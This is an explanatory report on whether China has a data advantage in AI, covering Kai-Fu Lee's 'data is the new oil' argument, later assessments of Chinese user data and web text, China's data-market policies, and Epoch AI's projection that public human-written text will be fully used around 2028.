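# Data as a Strategic Input to AI: China's Claimed Advantage and the Supply of Human Text

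## Data as a strategic input, and Kai-Fu Lee's claim about China

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) rests largely on machine learning, in which a computer system learns a task from examples rather than following rules written by people, as older systems did. Policy writers often describe machine learning as the product of three inputs: data, algorithms and computing power. Ben Buchanan called these the AI triad in a 2020 paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. He defined the field this way: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Data supplies the examples, and an algorithm is the procedure that turns them into a working model. Compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, carries out the procedure. Researchers count it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

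Buchanan wanted policymakers to understand how the three inputs work together, and wanted both technical and policy remedies for faults such as hidden bias. He did not ask for more attention to data itself. In a related *Foreign Affairs* article, whose opening CSET reprints, he wrote that data and algorithms already received an enormous amount of policy attention, while officials neglected compute. He regarded compute as a powerful point of leverage between countries. He did acknowledge that China's bureaucracy collects data on a massive scale.

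### How a system learns from data

Training consists of repeated guesses and corrections. A lender might train a model to predict default using records of a million past loans, each listing what the lender knew about the borrower and whether the borrower repaid. The model starts with arbitrary values for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. It computes a probability of default from one record with the outcome hidden. The training algorithm then compares that probability with what happened and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many millions of these steps, the parameters capture regularities that help to predict default, and the lender can apply the model to new applicants. The model will predict poorly for borrowers unlike any in the records, so the variety of the records matters as well as their number.

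Much of the dispute over China depends on the difference between user data and public text. User data is the record of what people do on apps, in shops and in public places. Companies use it to train predictive systems, such as those that recommend videos, recognise faces or flag fraudulent payments. The user's behaviour often supplies the correct answer for training, since a viewer either watches a recommended video or skips it. The company that runs the app usually keeps the records to itself.

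Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained on public text, which is writing that anyone can obtain, mostly from the web. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the text is split into tokens, units of about 0.8 of an English word, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The correct answer is whatever token comes next in the document, so nobody has to label the data. For GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, engineers gathered almost a trillion words, by Buchanan's account. They filtered these down to about 540 gigabytes and used them to train a model with around 175 billion parameters. Having many app users gives a company no special access to public text. The total supply of this text is limited, and the research organisation Epoch AI has tried to measure it.

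### Lee's argument

Kai-Fu Lee wrote his doctoral thesis on speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon, ran Google's operations in China and then founded Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests mostly in Chinese companies. His book *AI Superpowers* came out in September 2018. Its best-known line, quoted in a 2025 Wire China profile of Lee, is that in an age where data is the new oil, "China is the new Saudi Arabia."

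1. AI has passed from an era of discovery to an era of implementation. Practitioners everywhere know the main algorithms, so a discovery no longer gives its owner a long lead.
2. In implementation, a company with more data and competent engineers beats a company with better researchers and less data.
3. China has more users than the United States, and its companies record more of what each user does offline: what they eat, how they travel, what they pay for.
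4. Chinese companies will therefore build better AI products, and China will catch up with the United States and perhaps pass it.

Lee drew the first two steps from the history of his field. In *We Are Here To Create*, Lee (2018) counted only one breakthrough on the scale of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks, in the sixty years since 1957. He thought it pointless to predict the next one. In the late 1980s he had worked across the corridor from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, and he later concluded that neural networks had stalled in those years mainly because they lacked training data and compute. He said a person can learn to recognise people from hundreds of faces, while the networks "would love to see billions". In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he said that what mattered by 2018 was speed, execution,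 capital and access to data, and that China had an edge in each.

In his lecture slides *The Era of AI*, Lee (2020) reduced this to the equation "Big Market = Big Data = Best AI". The mechanism is a loop in which more data makes a better product, the product brings more users and revenue, the revenue pays for more scientists and machines, and the users generate more data. According to the same slides, China has 3 times as many mobile internet users as the United States, 10 times the food deliveries, 50 times the mobile payments and 300 times the shared-bike rides.

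IEEE Spectrum asked Lee whether Tencent, which owns the WeChat app, had more data than Google. He conceded that Google probably had more users. But he said Tencent's users shared a language, a culture and payment habits, whereas Google's data from Estonia might not help its work in India. He added that Tencent knew more about each person, because the average Chinese internet user spent half of their online time in WeChat, which offered the functions of sixteen American services he named.

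Lee's book, as quoted in SuperSummary's study guide *AI Superpowers*, lists data as one of four "building blocks" of an AI superpower, along with tenacious entrepreneurs, well-trained AI scientists and a supportive policy environment. Lee thought a large workforce of solid engineers would now matter more than elite researchers, in whom the United States was ahead. The four building blocks leave out compute, an omission that later mattered a good deal, although his slides include it in a separate list of technical conditions for AI.

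Lee's evidence relied heavily on payments. His slides put Chinese mobile payments in 2017 at $18.8 trillion, well above the country's GDP of $12.9 trillion. A payments total can exceed GDP because it counts every transfer, while GDP counts only final output. In an interview with CBBC Focus, the magazine of the China-Britain Business Council, he said Tencent and Alibaba had over a hundred times as much payment data as PayPal and probably ten times as much as Visa or Mastercard. The economist Preston McAfee disagreed in *Review of AI Superpowers*, judging Visa's transactions "similar in scale" to WeChat Pay's and China's advantage in financial data modest or non-existent. He said phone payments spread so fast in China because so many people there could not get credit cards. If so, the fifty-to-one ratio mostly measures how people pay and is weak evidence of how much data companies record. McAfee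 had held senior posts at Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, and Lee had investments in Chinese AI companies. Neither gave transaction counts for the card networks.

### The forecast and its revisions

Lee's forecast varied. Gao and Wu (2018), in *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*, reported a speech in which he expected China to be on an equal footing with the United States in five years. Ten days earlier, in The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018), he predicted that China would take the lead in the same time. His shortest forecast, as few as two years, came in a talk at New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*. Chandler (2018), in *How China’s Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, took Lee's book to mean "within a decade". The five-year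 forecast recurs, and it runs to the autumn of 2023.

Lee was more careful when he split AI by application in McKinsey Global Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee's perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence*. He said the United States was ahead in internet services, with China catching up. He expected the United States to keep its lead in business AI for probably five years or longer, because most Chinese companies had not yet digitised or organised their records. He expected China to lead in perception AI, which uses data from cameras and sensors, and gave the two countries even odds in robots and self-driving vehicles.

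Lee later said that China was behind in 2023. In a public talk, US-Asia Technology Management Center's *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025), he said that the large Chinese companies had declined to buy the thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) that language models needed because they saw no profit in them. They began in earnest when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and after about a year they had reached the second tier. The gap is now small. Fortune (2026) reported on a Stanford study that found the American lead nearly gone, and Shen, in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, cited an estimate that the gap between the most advanced models was 100 days. Lee's prediction was therefore about right in direction but too early. User data explains little of this. Lee attributes the lag to the companies' refusal to buy GPUs, and the recovery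 to investment, efficient engineering and the Chinese practice of publishing models for others to build on.

He has also narrowed the claim about data. In the 2025 talk he said that the book had meant "closed loop" data, which an app collects from its users' actions and feeds back into the model that serves them. He allowed that the United States might well have more data for training language models, since that text has to meet a certain standard of quality. The distinction is not only hindsight, because he had already asked for data "as closed-loop and as massive as possible" in a 2017 article for the World Economic Forum. But the forecast he based on such data was about AI in general. In Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models*, a 2026 interview, he said that China held the advantage in "AI 1.0" and lost it in "AI 2.0", when language models learned from a public internet whose English text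 was particularly good. He expects the advantage to return with audio, video and data from the physical world, partly because he thinks Chinese people object less to being recorded. He offered no measurements to support this prediction.

### The oil comparison

The phrase Lee borrowed predates the debate about AI. Clive Humby, a British mathematician, gave a speech called "Data is the new oil" at an Association of National Advertisers conference in 2006, according to *Data as a commodity*, a page by the ICO, the British data protection regulator. Humby had helped create the Tesco supermarket chain's loyalty card. His point, as the University of Sheffield's *Clive Humby* describes it, was that businesses have to refine raw data before they can use it. *The Economist* revived the comparison in May 2017 with an article about who controls the flow of data, which O'Reilly's *Data Is the New Oil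 That Keeps 1:1 Marketing Running Smoothly* summarises.

Humby was right that data needs refining. OpenAI's engineers threw out most of the text they had gathered for GPT-3, and Lee expected a long American lead in business AI because Chinese records were in poor order. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the comparison to oil was still too flattering. According to *It's Time for the Pentagon to Take Data Principles More Seriously* (Work and Dougherty, 2020), he preferred to treat data "as mineral ore", with a few gold nuggets in a lot of worthless rock. Lee's ratios measure only the quantity of data, which is of little use without some measure of its quality. However, Work and Dougherty blame bad data on lack of use, which supports Lee's case because Chinese app companies use their data constantly.

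Oil can also be burned only once, whereas any number of companies can train on the same records at the same time, and a copy costs almost nothing. User data is scarce because its holders refuse to share it, and in China the holders are rival companies. McAfee noted that WeChat Pay and Alipay together controlled the country's electronic payment records. A Chinese start-up without access to those records gains nothing from the amount of data in them.

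Data of one kind also cannot replace data of another. A refinery can process crude oil from many fields, but data on bike rides will not train a system to read X-rays. ITWeb Brainstorm's *It's the data, stupid* (2022) reports that the analyst Benedict Evans called the comparison between data and oil nonsense for this reason. Work and Dougherty likewise deny that data is "a fungible good". Lee relied on the same fact when he remarked that Estonian data might not help Google in India. McAfee used it to argue against Lee that if the Chinese market is as unusual as Lee's book claims, its data should be nearly useless elsewhere.

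Data also differs from oil in having diminishing returns. The millionth record usually improves a model much less than the first, while the millionth barrel of oil holds as much energy as the first. Suppose a lender uses *n* past loans to estimate the share *p* of borrowers who default. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). If the true rate is 5 percent, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 loans, 0.22 with 10,000, and 0.022 with a million. Adding the first 9,900 loans therefore reduces the error by about two points, and adding another 990,000 reduces it by only about a fifth of a point. By the same formula, having ten times as many records cuts the error to about a third, and having fifty times as many cuts it to about a seventh. Recommenders and face recognition are far more complicated than an average,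 and extra records keep helping with rare cases for a long time, but each addition still usually helps less than the one before.

McAfee also argued that data loses value with age at very different speeds, which partly supports Lee's claim. A photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge labelled fifty years ago is nearly as useful as a new one, while news data loses half its value in less than a day. Where tastes change that fast, as in McAfee's example of web search, every company is short of data on whatever is new, and the one with the largest current flow has a decisive advantage. He thought data was less likely to be the constraint in sorting photographs or handling customer complaints.

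Some of Lee's premises depend on the comparison of data to oil more than others. His premise that AI had shifted from discovery to implementation does not depend on it, and failed for other reasons. Researchers at Google had published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, a year before his book, and Lee now ranks it with deep learning among the great advances of his career. China's lead in users and offline records does not depend on the comparison either, because it can be counted directly. The think tank MacroPolo and CSET have both examined how much that lead is worth.

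The claim that more data beats better researchers depends heavily on the comparison of data to oil, because it assumes each new record is worth about as much as the last. Lee himself allowed an exception in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Kai-Fu Lee*, saying that data would probably be enough for trucks on highways but that fully self-driving cars were likely to require new technology. A narrower version of the claim is convincing. If two companies use similar methods on the same fast-changing task, the one with more fresh records should win. Lee's best example is ByteDance, which learned to predict what Chinese viewers wanted to watch and then succeeded abroad with TikTok, contrary to what one would expect from McAfee's doubts about exporting a data advantage. But TikTok also learns from its users abroad, so its success there does not show that the advantage came from Chinese records.

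Lee's conclusion that China gains in AI as a whole treats data on meals, bike rides and payments as one national reserve, which makes sense only if each kind of data can replace the others. If they can't, his argument supports only a narrower claim, that China has an advantage in particular products for which Chinese companies record the relevant behaviour and American companies do not. That claim does not cover pretraining on public text. Lee's recent forecasts look closer to the narrower claim. VentureBeat reported in October 2025 that he expected China to lead in consumer apps and robotics, and the United States to lead in business software and research.

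## Whether China has a data advantage: assessments from 2019 to 2026

In *Much Ado About Data* (2019), published ten months after Lee's book, Matt Sheehan of the think tank MacroPolo agreed that China produced a staggering amount of data, but thought that AI depended on more than quantity. He likened data to labour, since an economy depends on the skills and mobility of its workers as well as their number. He therefore compared China and the United States on five dimensions: quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access.

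### Five dimensions, and a test for each application

The South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* reported that Sheehan found the two countries tied on the quantity of data. Chinese companies could grow quickly at home, where 800 million people were online, but few had won users abroad. American companies had a smaller home market and drew most of their users from other countries. WeChat had 1.1 billion users, while Facebook had 2.3 billion. (WeChat's total is larger than the number of Chinese internet users, so it must include people abroad or people with several accounts.) Lee's ratio of three Chinese mobile internet users to every American one is therefore a poor guide to how much data a company holds.

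Sheehan gave China the lead in depth, meaning how many sides of a person's behaviour the records cover. Like Lee, he reasoned that Chinese apps recorded more of what people did offline. He also gave China the lead in access, by which he meant data from public spaces. Chinese cities shared camera and traffic data with companies such as Alibaba, and police forces worked with face recognition start-ups, partly to track the Uighur minority. Some American cities had banned face recognition. But he warned that many Chinese cameras had no AI attached, and that even those with it often could not store their data properly or combine it with other systems.

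Sheehan thought the United States led in quality, because its records were more accurate and its hospitals, companies and government offices had digitised far more of them. His example was a Chinese system for predicting days of severe smog, which would learn false correlations if officials trained it on inaccurate pollution records. He also thought the United States was clearly ahead in diversity, since Google and Facebook served more languages and ethnic groups than WeChat or Baidu. A system trained on a billion Chinese faces might perform poorly in Ethiopia or Norway. He conceded that Chinese companies had detailed records on both rich and poor consumers, which might help them in other emerging markets.

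The user counts are the only measurements in this comparison. Sheehan assigned the other leads by judgement, called the result a "relatively subjective" snapshot and invited suggestions for quantifying it. He also did not weight the dimensions, so China and America are not necessarily tied just because each leads on two.

Sheehan ended by warning that user data could matter less in both countries, and advanced chips and research talent more, if more AI systems generated their own training data in simulation. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had learned the board game Go this way.

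CSET's *Messier than Oil* (2020), a paper on military AI, opens with Lee's line about Saudi Arabia. It argues that comparing two countries' total data is an oversimplification, and that any advantage is specific to a particular application. A country reaches what the paper calls the "experimentation phase" once it has stored the data for an application digitally, then cleaned, labelled and prepared it for training. The country that gets there first can build that application sooner.

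The analysts therefore doubted that China's access to commercial data would help its armed forces much in operations. Military data is specific to its environment, and they saw little ability to transfer commercial data or models to military uses. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the paper, gives the example of a self-driving tank, which would learn little about crossing a muddy field from recordings of city traffic.

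*The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* (Ryseff, 2020) reported that Chinese AI experts believed their country's larger population and lax privacy controls gave it a durable advantage in collecting the best datasets. Both factors help with the quantity and depth of data, but the data still has to be cleaned and labelled.

CSET's conclusions are judgements about what a comparison of the two countries would have to cover, and the paper does not score them. Its standard is still useful for reading official statistics. According to Xinhua's *China's 2025 data production hits 52.26 zettabytes* (2026), the country's output rose 27 percent in a year to 52.26 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). Software and AI systems generated more than half of it. The total does not measure how much of the data anyone could use to train a model for a given task.

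### How much Chinese text there is

The dispute shifted from user data to public text with the rise of language models. Public text is much less of a national resource than payment records, because developers in Hangzhou and San Francisco can train on the same English web pages. The countries differ mainly in how much text exists in their own languages. A shortage of Chinese text should hurt a model most on subjects where English text is a poor substitute, such as Chinese law, slang or local history.

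The figure journalists usually cite for this shortage comes from W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. In August 2026 it put Chinese at 1.3 percent of websites and English at 49.5 percent. The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) presented the 1.3 percent as the Chinese share of "global web content", but W3Techs counts websites, not tokens. A forum with a hundred million posts counts the same as a restaurant's home page. If people in China do most of their writing on a few very large platforms, the measure will understate how much they write.

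Common Crawl gives a better indication. It is a non-profit archive of web pages, published roughly monthly, and many developers start from it when assembling pretraining text. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, read the language label on each record and found that 5.19 percent were mainly Chinese and 45.14 percent mainly English. They estimated that a monthly crawl contains about one terabyte of Chinese text. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) gives a similar figure of 5.6 percent of pages, while Chinese speakers make up 14.3 percent of the world's speakers.

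*WWW State of Multilingualism*, last updated in April 2026, gives a much higher estimate. Its publisher, OBDILCI, a group that studies languages on the internet, puts Chinese at 19 percent of all web pages but under 3 percent of those on the million most visited sites. OBDILCI attributes the difference to rankings of popular sites, which favour European languages.

| Source | What it counts | Chinese | English |
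|---|---|---|---|
| W3Techs | Websites | 1.3% | 49.5% |
| OBDILCI | Pages on the million most visited sites | 2.8% | 21.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Records in Common Crawl | 5.2% | 45.1% |
| OBDILCI | Pages on the whole web (estimate) | 19.0% | 20.1% |

None of these sources counts tokens. The Common Crawl figure, which is four times the W3Techs figure, is the most relevant to training because it describes text that developers can download.

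But much of that text is junk. Zhang and colleagues took a 1 percent sample of the Chinese text in the February crawl of each year from 2021 to 2026 and trained a tokenizer on each sample. A tokenizer is a program that merges characters that often appear together into tokens. They then had a model sort the tokens into categories using web search results. In 2026, 79.52 percent of the tokens were classed as pornography, gambling, gaming, video sites or meaningless phrases, and pornography alone made up 68.72 percent. The total was 38 percent in 2025, so a single crawl is an unreliable guide.

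The 79.52 percent figure also covers only tokens of three or more Chinese characters. Spam repeats stock phrases, which a tokenizer readily merges into long tokens, so spam's share of the whole text is probably lower. The audit did not cover English, so the result does not show that the Chinese web is dirtier than the English web.

Cleaning mostly solves the problem. In five of the eleven open Chinese collections audited, such tokens made up less than 1 percent of the total. Much Chinese text also survives filtering. *FineWeb2* (2025), a filtered collection of web text in languages other than English, contains about 544 billion words of Chinese in 636 million documents, second only to Russian. Chinese text is scarcer than English text, but it is still one of the larger supplies available to developers.

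### Closed apps and the share of Chinese in training

Some of the missing text is inside apps. A web crawler collects pages by following public links, which do not lead to private chats or to most of what people post in an app. The Next Web reported that WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, do not share their data with other developers. Their owners, Tencent and ByteDance, build language models themselves, so sharing the data would supply their competitors. Chinese law also restricts how private companies may collect, use and transfer personal data.

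Publishers are another obstacle. In a new translation, Huaxia Publishing House printed a warning forbidding its use for AI training. Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, wants the authorities to digitise archives, old manuscripts and records of dialects. The Next Web concludes that the shortage explains part of the gap between Chinese and American models, but gives no measurement to support this.

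Official figures seem to support the opposite view. Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, said in August 2025 that Chinese-language material made up more than 60 percent of the training data for most domestic models, and up to 80 percent for some, according to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). Nobody can check his summary without the developers' records.

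Even if it is right, a high share of Chinese text in a training set does not mean that the supply of Chinese text is large. Suppose a developer trains only on the Chinese and English pages of one crawl, uses every Chinese page once and wants Chinese to make up 60 percent of the training set. Chinese pages are 5.19 percent of the crawl, so the training set can be at most 5.19/0.6, or 8.65 percent of the crawl. The developer can then use English pages equal to only 3.46 percent of the crawl, and has to discard more than nine-tenths of the English pages.

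Few developers would want to do that. They may instead have bought Chinese books and articles, repeated the Chinese text they had, or added synthetic data. Liu may also have been describing smaller datasets from later stages of training. Any of these would reconcile his figure with the web statistics, even if Chinese text is not plentiful.

### Data as a factor of production

The Chinese government has treated the supply of data as a problem for industrial policy. In April 2020 it named data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. The idea is that companies should be able to value data, trade it and borrow against it. In 2022 the government set out a framework for data rights, and in 2023 it created the National Data Administration to develop the data market.

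Data exchanges are the main instrument. They are state-supervised marketplaces where companies and public bodies list datasets for sale, and where buyers can also find firms that clean data, value it or check that a sale is legal. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, describes the system. It reports that around 20 percent of data transactions went through the exchanges or were registered with them in 2024, up from under 5 percent in 2021.

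That share probably overstates how much the exchanges sell. By the same brief's figures, the exchanges in Guiyang, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing together traded about RMB 10 billion ($1.5 billion) in 2023, while estimates of the whole market exceed RMB 200 billion a year, so the four would have had about 5 percent of it. The staff warn that the figures conflict, and that some totals may include deals that the parties made elsewhere and only registered on the exchanges. They conclude that companies still trade most data through private agreements.

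Since January 2024, Chinese companies have also been able to record data as an asset in their accounts. By December 2025, 136 listed companies had recorded a total of RMB 3.8 billion, about $560 million. This is a small sum for a supposed strategic resource, although the rules value data at what it cost to produce, which can differ greatly from what it earns. In June 2026, the government stopped approving new securities backed by data assets. Local government financing companies had been using these securities to get around debt limits, and people in the industry doubted that the data would earn much.

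The government's latest effort is aimed more directly at training AI. The National Data Administration released a draft of its *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) for comment in April, and CSET translated that draft. It called for "a number of" datasets, validated in use, by the end of 2028, but did not specify their number or size. It also described a "data flywheel" in which applications generate data that improves the models behind them. This resembles Lee's loop, but Lee expected competition for users to drive it, whereas the plan relies on ministries, state-owned companies and local budgets.

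The agency published the final version on 8 June. Jiang (2026), in *The world faces an AI data crunch*, reported that this version kept the 2028 goal. Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, lists nineteen sectors in the final text, one more than in the draft. The added sector is social credit, the system that combines records from courts, tax offices and other authorities to rate how far people and companies comply with the law. Both versions also name five newer fields, including self-driving vehicles and embodied AI (AI that controls robots or other physical machines). The final plan encourages owners to list their datasets on the exchanges.

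By the official count, China had more than 35,000 "high-quality datasets" in June 2025, totaling over 400 petabytes. A year later it had about 120,000, totaling over 1,565 petabytes, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). The later total is around 78,000 times the volume of text in a monthly Common Crawl, so most of it can hardly be text and is presumably video, images and sensor readings.

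The count does not measure how useful the datasets are. Official standards require a high-quality dataset to improve a model's performance, but Hoffman points out that they also require a "correct" viewpoint and exclude content that violates "socialist core values".

### Factory and robot data

Chen (2026), in *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race*, reported that analysts see Chinese-language data as a "more winnable" contest for China than advanced chips, despite continuing problems of scarcity and quality. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's staff put more weight on data from factories and machines. Their premise is that developers have largely exhausted the open web, so public text gives nobody much of an advantage. In their view, data from inside companies and from the physical world remains scarce, and China has the factories and installed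 robots to produce it. The staff argue that as factories and warehouses add robots, their owners can record what the machines do and sell the records to other companies.

This is a better argument than Lee's general one because it includes a specific application and a reason why China should have more of the relevant data. Robots have no equivalent of the web to learn from, since people do not upload records of how hard they grip a cup. *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), from the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, lists datasets that developers need. One entry is for video of hands handling objects, filmed from the worker's point of view. Another is for recordings from robot grippers that combine images, distance measurements and force readings, with labels for the task and any errors.

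The same list suggests that ordinary factory work does not yet supply this data. An industrial arm that makes the same weld all day produces a long record with very little variety. The Commission's staff report that China has opened state-funded centres in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Hubei and elsewhere, where people train robots. The April draft also recommended simulation and synthetic data to expand the supply. If existing machines generated what developers needed, there would be less reason to pay for training centres or synthetic data. China may still gain an advantage, but more from its spending on data collection than from the number of robots it already has. The staff do not estimate how much this spending has improved Chinese robots.

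Their brief also contains much evidence against the broader strategy. Chinese local and provincial governments had published 478,205 open datasets by 2025, more than the 363,521 on the US government's data site in August 2026. But 85 percent of the data on China's open government platforms was incomplete as of 2023, and datasets on the local exchanges are often duplicates or of low quality. This fits Sheehan's 2019 judgement that China was behind on quality, although he had expected government spending to narrow the gap.

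Private companies are also unwilling to share. The large technology companies regard their records as a competitive advantage, and they have been wary of state-run exchanges since the government began its crackdown on the industry in 2020. The 2021 Data Security Law also requires the exchanges to give data to the police and state security on demand, which probably makes the companies more reluctant. The staff therefore expect most of the growth in data trading to come from traditional industries. Manufacturers may be more willing to sell than companies like Tencent, but they also have reasons to hold back, since a factory's records can reveal its methods to a competitor.

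### What became of Lee's forecast

China missed Lee's date of autumn 2023, but by early December 2026 it was close behind the United States. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis benchmark scores to compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. He calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which are American. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

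The gap between Chinese and American models reflects every difference between their developers, so it can't confirm Lee's argument about data or prove that a shortage of Chinese text does no harm. Chinese companies have had less access to advanced chips, and they differ from their American competitors in training methods, staff and budgets. American officials also accuse several of them of training on the outputs of American models, which would pass on some of the benefit of American data. A gap of three months could equally mean that Chinese data is worse and good engineering has made up for it, or that Chinese data is better and a shortage of chips has cancelled the benefit.

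To isolate the effect of data, researchers would have to train the same model design with the same compute, once on a Chinese developer's data and once on an American developer's, and compare the results. The leading companies do not publish these datasets. Raschka's comparison also leaves out video recommendation, payments and food delivery, where Chinese companies' user data should help them most.

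## Epoch AI's forecast of when public human text will be fully used

The total amount of human-written text on the public web limits Chinese and American developers alike. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2022), an Epoch AI paper rewritten with new methods in June 2024, gives the best-known estimate of that limit. It compares the data stock, the total number of tokens of public human-written text in existence, with the number of tokens developers use to train a single large model. Training datasets have grown much faster than the stock, and the paper forecasts when one will be as large as the stock.

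At that point, one training run would use the entire stock, and a developer who wanted a larger dataset would have no new human text to add.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

In 2022, Epoch projected that developers would exhaust high-quality English text before 2026. Its two methods gave median dates of early and mid-2024. Low-quality text would last until between 2030 and 2050. Epoch called its assumptions unrealistic because they left out major gains in data efficiency. Epoch staff estimated about a 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

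The 2024 version moved the median to 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in a summary with the same title, gave two reasons. In 2022 they had assumed that high-quality text was about half scraped web pages and half curated collections such as books and scientific papers, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text, which is far more plentiful, can produce better models than curated collections, so the estimate rose fivefold. Models can also train on the same text several times with little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

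Together these changes multiply the estimated stock by 10 to 25. If datasets grow 2.4 times a year, as the 2024 version assumes, the larger stock delays the forecast date by 2.6 to 3.7 years, which is most of the shift. The old estimate of the stock had plainly proved too low by then. Epoch AI's table of models shows that Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens.

### How much text there is

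Epoch AI estimated the stock of text from the number of web pages, the average amount of text per page and the average size of a token. It put the indexed web, the pages that search engines can find, at about 250 billion pages, using Google's index as a proxy. Pages in Common Crawl average about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes.

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

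Epoch's published median is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion tokens, presumably because its researchers ran simulations that drew each number from a range. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of pages, which has a lopsided range of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. The 95 percent interval for the result is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens. Their method for inferring the size of Google's index implies that the index has barely grown in a decade, which they found odd because people keep publishing new pages. They settled on a growth rate for the stock of between 0 and 10 percent a year.

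As a check, Epoch AI estimated how much text internet users write. It put uploads in 2024 at 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens and the accumulated total at about 3,100 trillion. That total includes text behind logins, so it is only an upper limit for the indexed web.

Much of the indexed web is junk, in English as well as Chinese. The authors judged that developers could keep between 10 and 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models noticeably worse. The low end reflects an experiment by Marion and colleagues (2023), who got their best results from about a tenth of the raw text. The authors then multiplied what remained by 3 to 5 to allow for repetition, meaning training on the same text more than once. With values near the middle of both ranges, the calculation is:

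510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

This is the effective stock. Epoch AI's summary instead gives 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The difference hardly affects the forecast, because datasets that grow 2.4-fold a year would make it up in four months.

### What repetition is worth

The allowance for repetition comes from experiments that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023. They found that a model trained four times on a quarter of the text does about as well as one trained once on all of it, and that further passes help less and less. Their results implied that repetition could multiply a dataset's value by at most 3 to 15 times. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the top of that range to 5 because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of passes.

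Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model can get when text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text and measured the loss, a score of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Repeating the text lowered the loss at first. After too many passes, the models overfitted, learning the peculiarities of the training text, and the loss rose again. Making the model larger eventually had the same effect. This contradicts the formula fitted by Muennighoff's group, in which more passes never raise the loss. That group had noticed the problem and left most of the overfitted runs out of the fit.

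Kim and colleagues found a remedy in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, following

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Even an infinitely large model would therefore not get below 3.43 on that text. But training several models separately and averaging their predictions did better, and three models of 300 million parameters each were enough to beat that limit. By combining larger models with more of them, the researchers estimated that they could reach a loss for which the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text. Much of the benefit also survives in a model that is cheap to run: a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate eight kept 83 percent of the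 improvement.

A fivefold saving would delay Epoch's date by almost two years if it held for the largest models. That is far from certain, because the test used only 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of the effective stock, and the 5.17 figure compares limits that nobody can reach in practice. In a more practical test, the researchers continued training an existing model on mathematical text, and their method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

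### How fast training datasets grow

Villalobos and colleagues estimated demand by averaging two projections, one of which extends the past trend in dataset size. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest had reached about 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest datasets would reach 400 trillion tokens in 4.2 years, sometime in 2028.

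The other projection starts from compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens needs *C* = 6*ND* operations. Compute-optimal training is the split between model size and amount of text that gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that it takes about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting *N* = *D*/20 gives *C* = 6*D*²/20, and therefore

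*D* = √(20*C*/6)

A hundred times more compute therefore requires only ten times more text. For *C* = 5×10^28 operations, the formula gives about 400 trillion tokens, which is the whole effective stock. Epoch AI expected a training run of that size in 2028.

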